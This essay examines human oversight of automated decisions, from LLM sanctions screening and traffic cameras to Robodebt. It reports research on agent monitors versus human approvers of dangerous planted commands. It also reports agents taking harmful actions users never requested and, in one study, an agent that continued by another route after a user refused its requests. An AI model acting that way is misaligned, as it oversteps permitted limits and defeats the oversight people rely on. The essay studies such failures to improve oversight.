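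Huyut's test in November 2026 did cover people's names. Three open models, which a bank can run on its own computers, decided whether to clear alerts under a written policy. They sent 0.6 to 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 to an investigator, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule that cleared customers only when the birth dates conflicted. But the models also cleared about 2% of the sanctioned people who had raised an alert, while the rule cleared none of them once Huyut had excluded 21 faulty test cases.

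The models made different errors. One treated small differences in birth dates as conflicts, contrary to the policy it was given. Another often analysed the case correctly but then cleared the customer anyway. Huyut suggests using ordinary software to compare the dates and asking the model only about the names. This combination still needs testing, but it makes sense to use the model only for the part that a simple rule does badly. Huyut also recommends that people review a sample of the alerts the model clears, since any listed person it missed would be among them.

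OpenSanctions, which runs a database of listed people and politicians, describes another safeguard in *How LLMs are changing screening*. It uses two models to decide whether two records describe the same person. One model proposes an answer, the other searches for evidence against it, and a person decides when their results differ. The records of two Austrian council deputies were 97% similar, but a model detected that they served in different villages, Schlins and Schruns. OpenSanctions uses this method to tidy its own database, where a mistake is easier to correct than a payment to a listed person.

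### What a wrongly stopped customer can do

The quickest remedy is usually to give the bank something that distinguishes the customer from the listed person, such as a full date of birth or a passport. About 44% of British firms told the FCA that they resolve alerts on customers' names within one working day on average, but over a quarter take three to five days. The FCA also found customer records with missing or placeholder birth dates, which make it harder to clear somebody with a common name.

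The same match may stop a customer again after they have been cleared, so some companies keep a "false hit list" of people they have already cleared. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2015) reported that OFAC issued guidance on these lists in 2015. The lists spare customers a lot of trouble, but a company has to recheck its own list whenever the government's list changes, because someone it cleared earlier may have been added since.

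Complaining can be frustrating. When Ramirez contacted TransUnion, it again called him a "potential match" for names on the list in two mailings, according to SCOTUSblog, which covers the Supreme Court. The company eventually removed the alert.

Getting off the sanctions list is a separate procedure, and it doesn't help someone who merely shares a name with a listed person. People who are listed have to persuade the government to remove them. In the United States they petition OFAC, and in Britain they ask the minister to revoke the listing and can then go to court. A bank can't remove anyone from the list, even if it thinks the case against them is weak.

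Banks have a clearer route of appeal than their customers do. A company that OFSI fines can ask a minister to reduce or cancel the penalty, whereas a customer whose payment is delayed mostly depends on the bank's goodwill. In the EU, from July 2027, a person will have to be meaningfully involved when a bank uses automation to decide whether to accept or keep a customer, and the customer will be able to demand an explanation and challenge the decision. That should help people who lose an account, but it may not cover a single delayed payment. A deadline for clearing each held payment, with compensation if the bank misses it, would give banks a financial reason to check faster and stop fewer people.

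## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers can catch a useful share of a machine's mistakes when they have few cases to review and have information the machine lacks. They catch very few when they approve one routine request after another. In an experiment with more than 1,000 people, reviewers stopped only about one in seven clearly dangerous commands.

The usual answer to worries about automated enforcement is to keep a "human in the loop", but the phrase alone guarantees little. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a typical definition, which asks only for human input "at some level", and calls it practically meaningless. Reviewers have also had mixed results. Queensland's state reviewers stopped thousands of doubtful fines, but police checks in England missed the motorway camera fault for years, and a reviewer at Halifax dismissed a correct warning about a sanctioned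 customer.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when they mostly cannot.

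An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody sign off every output. Giving officials real discretion is a stronger safeguard, but only if they use it well. Many show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Someone may overlook a problem because no alarm went off, or follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges overrule algorithms more readily, but often to detain people the algorithm would release, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

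The obvious ways to improve human review have also disappointed. In the studies Green collected, explaining an algorithm's output didn't help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. Training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. These results are not very surprising, since an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to spot its errors.

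Green's second complaint is that requiring human review makes it easy to overlook the responsibility of the leaders who chose the system. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had chosen to use such a system.

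Green would therefore make agencies justify an algorithm before using it. They would have to show that the use is acceptable at all, that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that the decision doesn't depend heavily on individual discretion. If they want people to oversee the algorithm, they would have to test whether people can do so, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology.

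Requiring evidence that reviewers can do their job is an excellent idea. The rest of the proposal is somewhat lopsided, because an agency has to justify the algorithm but not the officials whose decisions it would change. Green accepts that algorithms sometimes predict more accurately and fairly than public servants. Where that is true, delaying an algorithm for years of tests and hearings also harms people. Requiring public approval does little to protect people whom the majority doesn't mind punishing.

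Much of Green's evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge can't see the answer, whereas a Queensland reviewer can often see whether a driver is holding a phone. Reviewers may do much better when checking a visible fact. Green also concedes that better design could help, though how much is unknown. One promising technique is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's.

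### When a second opinion makes things worse

The best overview of the experiments is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

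On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two tasks from a single study in the meta-analysis show the pattern. The AI was equally accurate at both.

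| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. Participants could barely recognise fake hotel reviews, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. Across the experiments, showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

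Some arithmetic shows why review gets harder as machines improve. Suppose a machine gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those mistakes but also overturns a share w of the correct decisions. Review improves accuracy only if

ec > (1 − e)w.

If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only by overturning wrong decisions at more than nine times the rate of correct ones. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer has to overturn wrong decisions at more than 99 times the rate of correct ones. At that error rate, a reviewer who corrected 80% of the mistakes would still add more errors than they removed if they overturned more than about 0.8% of the correct decisions.

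Accuracy isn't the only aim in enforcement, though. A reviewer who can only cancel fines will let some offenders go, but that may be worth it to spare innocent drivers.

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used artificial tasks, and all predate today's models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. The difference between the two kinds of task seems more informative than the average. If that difference still holds, better AI will create more cases like the hotel reviews, where giving a person the final say makes the results worse.

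In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a US city where judges could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random, which supports Green's view of the typical reviewer. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court could look for those judges and learn what they do differently.

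A randomised trial, by contrast, suggests keeping the judge. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), researchers randomly assigned whether a judge received an algorithm's risk assessment. The advice did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made them less accurate. Both studies have to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, so neither is conclusive.

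Judges may follow an algorithm for reasons other than automation bias. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendations. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges risk less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. Training judges in how the algorithm works would not change that incentive. The effect across all cases is probably smaller, since *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, found that AI advice had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

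### One dangerous command among many

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending payments. Many agents ask for approval before each action. A programmer using one may see dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, nearly all of them harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people catch dangerous requests from Claude Code, a coding agent built on the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that it was a coding study. The testers worked with the agent and approved or rejected its requests. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command didn't run it, because only the text had changed.

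The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's AI monitor, which checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the monitor allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
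|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person had also had to approve every command that the monitor allowed, the number of blocked commands would have risen only from 937 to 943. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the monitor caught and 5% of those that it missed. Six extra blocks are too few for a precise estimate, but people seem to have helped least with the commands that the monitor missed.

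The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The monitor's rate did not fall. The testers' drop would be expected with approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless requests start approving them without reading. But part of the drop may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

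The experiment probably understates what a careful programmer can do. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. They also lacked knowledge that a programmer would have at work, such as which database holds the customers' records. Each tester saw a single, obvious danger, so the results are weak evidence about subtle ones. It would also help to know how often the testers and the monitor blocked harmless commands, because blocking everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product before making it the default.

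Even so, a rate much better than 13.6% would still be poor. Evidence from ordinary use is consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

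Many programmers have already stopped reviewing agents' requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command without making its effects clear. An approval requirement offers no protection when people switch it off, and it may be worse for them to approve requests without reading them if others believe that somebody is checking.

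### Asking people better questions

Claude Code users approve 97% of single commands but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. This suggests that people think about plans but approve commands without much thought. A plan describes what the agent will do in terms of the user's goal, while a command may be one line that runs a script whose contents the user never sees. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), requests to approve single commands are the most common kind in products and tend to give the user the least information.

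But the two percentages measure different things. A user may reject a safe plan because it takes the wrong approach, while most single commands deserve approval. To show that people catch more danger in plans, someone would have to plant dangerous steps in them and count how many of those steps people notice. It still seems right to ask people about goals and scope, where they know more than the machine. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with agents, recommends settling both before a task begins. But an agent can depart from an approved plan, so something has to check its individual actions.

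People did much better in an experiment where violations were common and the requests were in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who approved each action individually blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. The frequent violations may have kept them alert, but the actions were also easier to understand than computer commands.

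Reducing the number of requests did not help by itself. A second group saw only ten requests, chosen by a model, and blocked 53.9% of the seven excessive actions among them. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. Some may have approved the travel insurance because they wanted it. But when people already know they never want something, a "never" rule is a better safeguard than asking again, because it blocks the action every time.

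People are also poor judges of their own reviewing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the defects, and some found the relevant evidence but misread it. So reviewers may sincerely tell an organisation that review is working when it isn't.

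### The Tumbler Ridge referral decision

Careful deliberation can also end badly. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for activity related to gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not report it. OpenAI's vice-president for global policy later told Canada's AI minister in a letter that staff had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" the company required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

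In February 2026 a banned OpenAI user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI then discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised that the company had not alerted the police.

OpenAI had started to loosen its referral criteria some months before the letter. The company no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it reports that user, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it found the account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags an account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a further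 step for serious cases, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria.

Who made the decision is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 lawsuits alleging that safety staff recommended telling the police and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the allegations about the company's decision-making false. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. Neither side's account suggests that people dismissed a warning without reading it. The reviewers recognised the danger but lacked the power to act on it if the lawsuits are right, while the threshold decided the outcome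 if OpenAI is right.

The shooting alone doesn't show that the threshold was wrong. Suppose a company bans 2,000 accounts a year over violent conversations, and one of the users goes on to kill. Reporting all of them would send the police to 1,999 people who would have hurt nobody, some of whom were writing fiction or in distress. A lower threshold might still be right, because a death is much worse than an unnecessary visit, but that depends on how many people the company would report, what the police would do and how often they could prevent an attack. Jung (2026), a Korean lawyer, notes in the column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that nobody has yet established whether a report would have prevented this shooting.

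A better argument against the old threshold, and one that doesn't rely on hindsight, is that people planning violence have no reason to tell a chatbot when and where they will attack. A test that looks for such details will miss many of these people. OpenAI could check whether its looser criteria work by recording how many referrals the police consider credible. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026. Outsiders would need similar figures for violence referrals, along with their outcomes, to judge the present threshold.

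Companies have awkward incentives here too. Jung observes that a company may face a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy complaint if it reports, and that a company that looks for threats may bear more responsibility than one that doesn't. Jung recommends settling in advance who makes the decision and by what criteria, and keeping a tamper-proof record of the reasons. Such a record would have resolved much of what is now disputed in the lawsuits.

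### What reviewers need to do the job

Whether reviewers catch mistakes depends first on how many cases they get, because their attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a monitor that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. It argues that by the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one too. An organisation can cap each reviewer's load, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends, but it then has to decide how to handle the cases above the cap. Letting a machine handle minor actions that are easy to undo is usually better than making every reviewer hurry.

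Reviewers also need enough time for each case, and putting the action on hold can provide it if the delay does little harm. But extra time does little to help a reviewer who sees only what the machine saw and is worse at interpreting it. Reviewers can correct the machine when they have information it lacked. For example, a bank analyst with a passport can correct a filter that compared two names, and a programmer may know that a database is in use. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is consistent with its experiment because such changes are relatively rare and the programmer often knows what depends on them.

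A reviewer who finds a mistake must be able to stop the action, and ideally to reverse it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. A refusal should apply to the outcome the person wanted to prevent, whichever command the agent tries next.

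The number of overrides is a poor measure of whether human review is working. A reviewer who rejects 3% of requests may be careless, or 97% of the requests may be harmless. A better test is to plant known violations among the real cases and count how many the reviewer finds. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes doing this at AI companies by measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the staff. A hundred planted cases would measure one reviewer's catch rate to within about ten percentage points, and finding some of them might help the reviewer stay alert. The test should also include harmless cases that look suspicious, since otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

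## What is gained and lost when no person has discretion?

Discretion is an official's freedom not to enforce a rule, or to enforce it more lightly, in a particular case. Removing it prevents officials from singling out people they dislike. But it also removes leniency that lawmakers expected when they wrote many laws, and leaves nobody to respond to situations they didn't foresee. Lawmakers can write much of the leniency into the rule itself, as a margin of tolerance or a smaller fine, but a person is still needed to handle unforeseen cases.

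Using discretion is a different job from catching the machine's mistakes, because a reviewer may agree that a driver was speeding and still think the driver shouldn't have to pay the fine.

### The case for preserving inefficiency

Legislators who set speed limits expected the police to catch few speeders and to let some of those go. Woodrow Hartzog, quoted in Hot Air's *Why robocops need to be less efficient than human cops* (2014), warns that automating such a law "can have unforeseen consequences". If the fine is $200 and the police catch 1 speeding trip in 100, speeding costs a driver an average of $2 per trip. A camera that catches every trip raises that average to $200, an increase that legislators never voted for.

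Hartzog and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who automates one step should keep some human inefficiency in another, usually a later one. If machines do the surveillance, people should review what the machines flag. If machines also judge the cases, people should review the judgements, and if machines impose the penalties, people should hear the appeals.

Leniency is only one of their reasons for keeping human discretion. Programmers have to decide in advance how a system will respond to every situation, and they will miss some. A robotic car might crawl along a freeway at 15 miles per hour because a repair crew forgot to take down an electronic construction sign. The police have limited staff, so they have to put serious offences first. People also sometimes change unjust laws by breaking them, as Martin Luther King and Gandhi did, which would be impossible if machines prevented every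 breach.

Hartzog and colleagues cite with approval an ordinance drafted in Iowa City, which bars the city from using automatic surveillance to enforce traffic law unless an officer at the scene witnesses the violation and personally issues the ticket on the spot. But the ordinance gives up most of a camera's benefit, because cameras reduce crashes partly by working at times and places where no officer is present. It also brings back the roadside encounter and the officer's choice of whom to ticket. Having an officer check photographs, as in Modesto, keeps a person's judgement with much smaller drawbacks.

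Leniency, attention to circumstances and some limit on the amount of enforcement seem worth preserving, and an agency can provide each without the others. Inefficiency has no value in itself, since a slow review that never changes an outcome only wastes money.

### Is random leniency fair?

The simplest way to imitate patchy enforcement would be to program a system to ticket one speeder in four. The article excerpted on Hot Air points out that somebody would have to explain this to the family of anyone killed by a speeder the system had let off. Witmer-Rich (2016), in *Arbitrary Law Enforcement is Unreasonable*, objects to arbitrariness in ordinary policing too, and wants the police to be accountable for their enforcement policies.

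A lottery is at least fairer than an officer's prejudice, because every speeder has the same chance of a ticket. But it is usually better to fine every speeder a smaller amount. Fining four speeders $10 each costs drivers as much in total as fining one of them $40, but it treats all four alike and shows each of them that someone is enforcing the limit. Since the size of the fine made little difference in Ricany, cutting the penalty is the natural response when automation makes detection much more likely.

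A fixed margin like Ricany's can replace the leniency officers show drivers barely over the limit. This doesn't fully answer the bereaved family, because a driver within the margin can also kill someone. But the authorities could at least show they had applied the same rule to everyone.

A tolerance margin above the speed limit doesn't help a driver who is 30 over with a dying passenger. That driver needs someone who can listen to the reason and cancel the fine. If the reviewer also records why the fine was cancelled, the next driver in the same position can expect the same treatment.

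### Joh's case for machines

Automated enforcement often removes discretion that officers were using badly. Joh (2007) points out in *Discretionless Policing* that American traffic codes give officers a reason to stop almost anyone. Police use minor violations as a pretext to look for drugs and guns, and evidence suggests that they stop Black and Latino drivers out of proportion to their numbers. Research suggests that minority drivers don't break traffic laws significantly more than white drivers do.

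Courts offer these drivers little help. In *Whren v. United States*, plainclothes vice officers in Washington stopped two Black men for turning without a signal and driving off too fast, and then arrested them on drug charges. Police policy told plainclothes officers not to make ordinary traffic stops. The Supreme Court still upheld the stop, because the traffic violation gave the officers legal grounds for it, whatever their real motive.

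In Joh's alternative, cars would broadcast their speed and any defects to roadside receivers. A driver might get a dashboard warning for a first violation and a ticket in the mail for a second. Joh lists the seven reasons that police most often give for traffic stops and finds six suitable for automation: speeding, record checks, vehicle defects, running red lights, illegal turns and drunk driving. The seventh, seat belt violations, is uncertain. Police stopped nine million drivers for speeding alone in 2002, so even a partial switch would prevent a great many encounters.

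The plan works only if the police give up the stops that the machines replace. If a city installs the technology and its officers keep making those stops, drivers face more surveillance and just as much bias.

Joh also considers why people might resist automated enforcement. The criminologist Ronald Clarke suggested that they want "a sporting chance" of getting away with everyday offences. Joh replies that wanting to escape the law doesn't justify escaping it, which seems right. Joh gives more weight to the case of a driver who runs a red light at a deserted rural junction, where stopping serves no purpose. Someone would still have to judge such cases on appeal, so discretion would not disappear. But an appeal leaves a written record, whereas there is usually very little record when an officer lets one driver go and searches the next.

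This is the strongest part of Joh's argument, and it is largely compatible with the case for inefficiency. Hartzog and colleagues cite Joh's work and accept that removing discretion has advantages in some areas. Both sides could support having a machine treat every car alike and a person hear drivers' excuses afterwards. They disagree more about whether anyone should choose which drivers to stop.

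Bias can also remain in the choice of camera sites. The Wire's *Traffic Cameras in Chicago Disproportionately Ticket Black and Latino Motorists* describes disparities in several American cities. Rochester, New York, ended its red-light cameras in 2016, partly because drivers from low-income neighbourhoods got the most tickets. In Washington, cameras in Black neighbourhoods issued a disproportionate share of tickets. These disparities don't show that the cameras ticketed anyone wrongly, and some of the sites may have been more dangerous. Still, a city can publish its list of sites and correct it in one decision, which is far easier than correcting thousands of decisions by individual officers.

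Cities can also keep human discretion but take it away from the police. In July 2020 Berkeley, California, voted to have unarmed civil servants enforce its traffic laws, according to The Appeal's *Key Challenges for Automated Traffic Enforcement*. That would make stops less dangerous and pretextual searches less likely, although civil servants can also be biased about whom to stop.

### What the police might lose

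Twelve years later, Joh was more worried about what automation would do to the police themselves. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (Joh, 2019) predicts that officers will lose skills as machines take over their tasks, as metalworkers did when they became machine operators. American courts defer to officers' judgement about who looks suspicious because they regard it as a trained skill. In the case that first allowed police to stop and frisk people, the Supreme Court stressed that the officer had 30 years' experience of spotting thieves. If software decides who is suspicious, courts largely lose that reason to defer.

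Routine work also brings officers into contact with the public. Someone whose only dealings with the police are a ticket in the mail and an armed stop has little chance to learn to trust them. Automation could free officers from paperwork and give them more time in the neighbourhood, but a city that buys machines to save money may employ fewer officers instead.

Joh's third worry is similar to Hartzog and colleagues'. Limited budgets and hostile residents have always restricted how much policing a city can do. When enforcement is cheap and nearly invisible, neither restricts it much, so any limit has to come from the law.

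The loss of skill also matters for appeals. People who have only ever handled the hardest cases may be worse at recognising what makes a case unusual. Having reviewers regularly judge a sample of ordinary cases would probably help, even where the machine is reliable.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

*Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), in which 52 programmers automated the same speed limit, shows that removing officers' discretion can transfer it to someone else. The programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks, speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and a file of realistic speed limits for the route.

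The researchers gave three groups different instructions. The first had to implement "the letter of the law". The second had to implement the law's intent, which Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes as tolerating minor infractions. The third received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, along with a spoken briefing on it.

Ticket counts ranged from none to more than 500, a spread that can occur even if no one makes a programming error. Suppose, for example, that a sensor takes one reading per second and a car exceeds the speed limit three times, for a minute each time and never by more than 6 miles per hour.

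| How the programmer reads the rule | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit is an offence | 180 |
| Each continuous stretch above the limit is an offence | 3 |
| Each trip can involve only one offence | 1 |
| Only speeds at least 10 miles per hour over count | 0 |

A speed limit sets how fast people may drive but doesn't define how to count violations. Legislators never had to settle that, because an officer with a radar gun takes one reading and writes one ticket. Most officers also allow drivers 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit before they act.

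The specification reduced the variation between programs but did not eliminate it. An agency should therefore write down how to count offences and what margin to allow, then test the finished program on recorded drives before using it to fine anyone. The counting method and the margin are policy choices, so people with the authority to make rules should set and publish them.

When the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, nearly all said no, and one said she would if she could add an exception for herself.

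Adding a lawyer to the programming team may not help much. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into software that would tell users how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a senior law student. Even when the team included a law student, most of the tools gave incorrect advice and made the law look stricter than it was, and the participants didn't notice. Practising lawyers with more time might have done better. But if programmers tend to err towards strictness, an unchecked program will probably punish too many people.

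Baseball had a similar problem with an even simpler question, whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, a box above home plate that the rulebook defines by the batter's shoulders, trousers and knees. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Major League Baseball took seven years to settle how a machine should decide this. The league had 12 high-speed cameras at each tracked field, but it still had to choose which zone to enforce, because umpires had never applied exactly the one in the rulebook. The zone it chose for major-league games in 2025 also differed from the rulebook's.

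### When people accept a machine's decision

People tend to think a decision is less fair when a machine makes it. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments on how fair ordinary people considered legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. People rated the AI judge as less fair, but giving the parties a hearing narrowed the gap, as did making the AI's decisions easier to understand.

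That is encouraging, because a machine can offer everyone a hearing at little cost. But participants were judging imagined cases, and people with a real fine to pay may react differently. Agencies may also offer hearings just to make people feel better, and a hearing that can never change the result isn't worth much, even if it feels fair.

People seem more comfortable with a machine that only advises. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* used a nationally representative survey in Kenya to test reactions to an AI law clerk, which could inform a legal decision but did not make it. Respondents considered its influence no less legitimate than a human clerk's, but this doesn't show that they would accept an AI judge.

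Baseball offers a rare comparison of three complete systems. In 2024 the league asked players, coaches and fans which they preferred, and Wang and colleagues report the answers:

| Preferred system | Players and coaches | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| Umpire makes each call, and teams can challenge it before the machine | 54% | 47% |
| Umpire makes every call | 38% | 30% |
| Machine makes every call | 8% | 23% |

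92% of players and coaches wanted a person to make the first call, but 62% wanted the machine to have some role. The league adopted the challenge system for the 2026 season. A team can keep challenging until it has lost two challenges in a game, so it has a reason to let small errors pass. This reverses the usual order for fines, because a person decides first and the machine is used on appeal.

The result may not carry over to law enforcement, where few people enjoy the human drama. But it suggests that asking people to choose between a human and a machine is too crude, since the most popular option used both. In the researchers' interviews, fans praised the machine for getting calls "correct" even though it was not enforcing the strike zone defined in the rulebook. A system can be popular and still apply the wrong rule, so agencies need to measure its errors separately from its popularity.

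Joh's later article cites research on procedural justice, the study of how fair treatment affects people's view of authority. The research found that treating people fairly does more for the legitimacy of the police than deciding in their favour, for example by not giving them a ticket. If the same is true of machines, an agency can't make up for a confusing process by being lenient. But this research was about human officials, and drivers may care more about the outcome when there is no officer to be polite or rude.

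The added value of a human appeal is harder to estimate. An agency could measure it by randomly assigning appeals to a person or a machine and asking the people who lost how fairly they had been treated, since winners are likely to be satisfied either way. The appeal also has to be easy to use. According to Robohub, law professor Harry Surden drew this lesson from automatic copyright removals on platforms such as YouTube, and argued that appealing should be as easy as taking something down.

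### Who gets to reach a person

Some people also have more access to human discretion than others. In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque uses the title phrase to mean the unearned ability to avoid an AI system and get personal treatment instead. In one American example, software flags poor families for possible child mistreatment when they seek publicly funded mental health care, while richer families who pay a private therapist for the same conditions never appear in the data. On social media, governments and prominent users can avoid the crude automated moderation that everyone else gets.

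The Meta users who got help only through a newspaper or employees they knew fit this pattern. They had contacts that most users lack, though they were not especially powerful. If errors fall mainly on people who can't complain effectively, those who run the system will also hear less about the errors.

Dealing with a machine instead of a person is sometimes a privilege. In Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Mean Cops Won't Have Excuses to Pull People Over*, Joh predicts that affluent people will be the first to buy self-driving cars and so to escape traffic stops, while less well-off people keep facing the police as they do now. Whether a person or a machine treats people better varies, and wealthier people are usually freer to choose between them.

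An agency can reduce this inequality by giving everyone the same route to a person, with the same deadline, and by recording who uses it. If appeals succeed much more often when they come through a lawyer, a journalist or a friend on the staff, people with equally good cases are probably losing when they use the ordinary route.

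## When have courts and inquiries rejected automated penalties, and what must a person decide?

Courts and inquiries have rejected automated penalties when an agency treated a guess as proof and left the accused to disprove it. Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands all did this to people on state benefits, and in each place officials helped cause and prolong the failure. European and British law now gives people a right to human involvement in many automated decisions, and American law sometimes requires a hearing before the state takes someone's money. None of these rules specifies exactly how much the human has to do.

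### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and was supposed to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the software therefore spread the income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The scheme treated anyone who could not explain a difference as owing a debt.

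Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and truthfully reports no income while on benefits for the other half.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income reported to the benefits agency | Not on benefits | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income per fortnight | None | A$1,000 |

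This person seems to have hidden A$13,000, even though the tax record and the arithmetic are correct. Averaging works for people with steady pay, who are the least likely to need benefits.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 per person. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and deducting money from later benefits.

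People made the decisions that mattered most. In late 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the actual income for each fortnight. The proposal sent to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. A tribunal then rejected averaging in many cases, but the government kept using it. An official who checked each debt against the software's rules would have approved nearly all of them, because the averaging rule itself was at fault.

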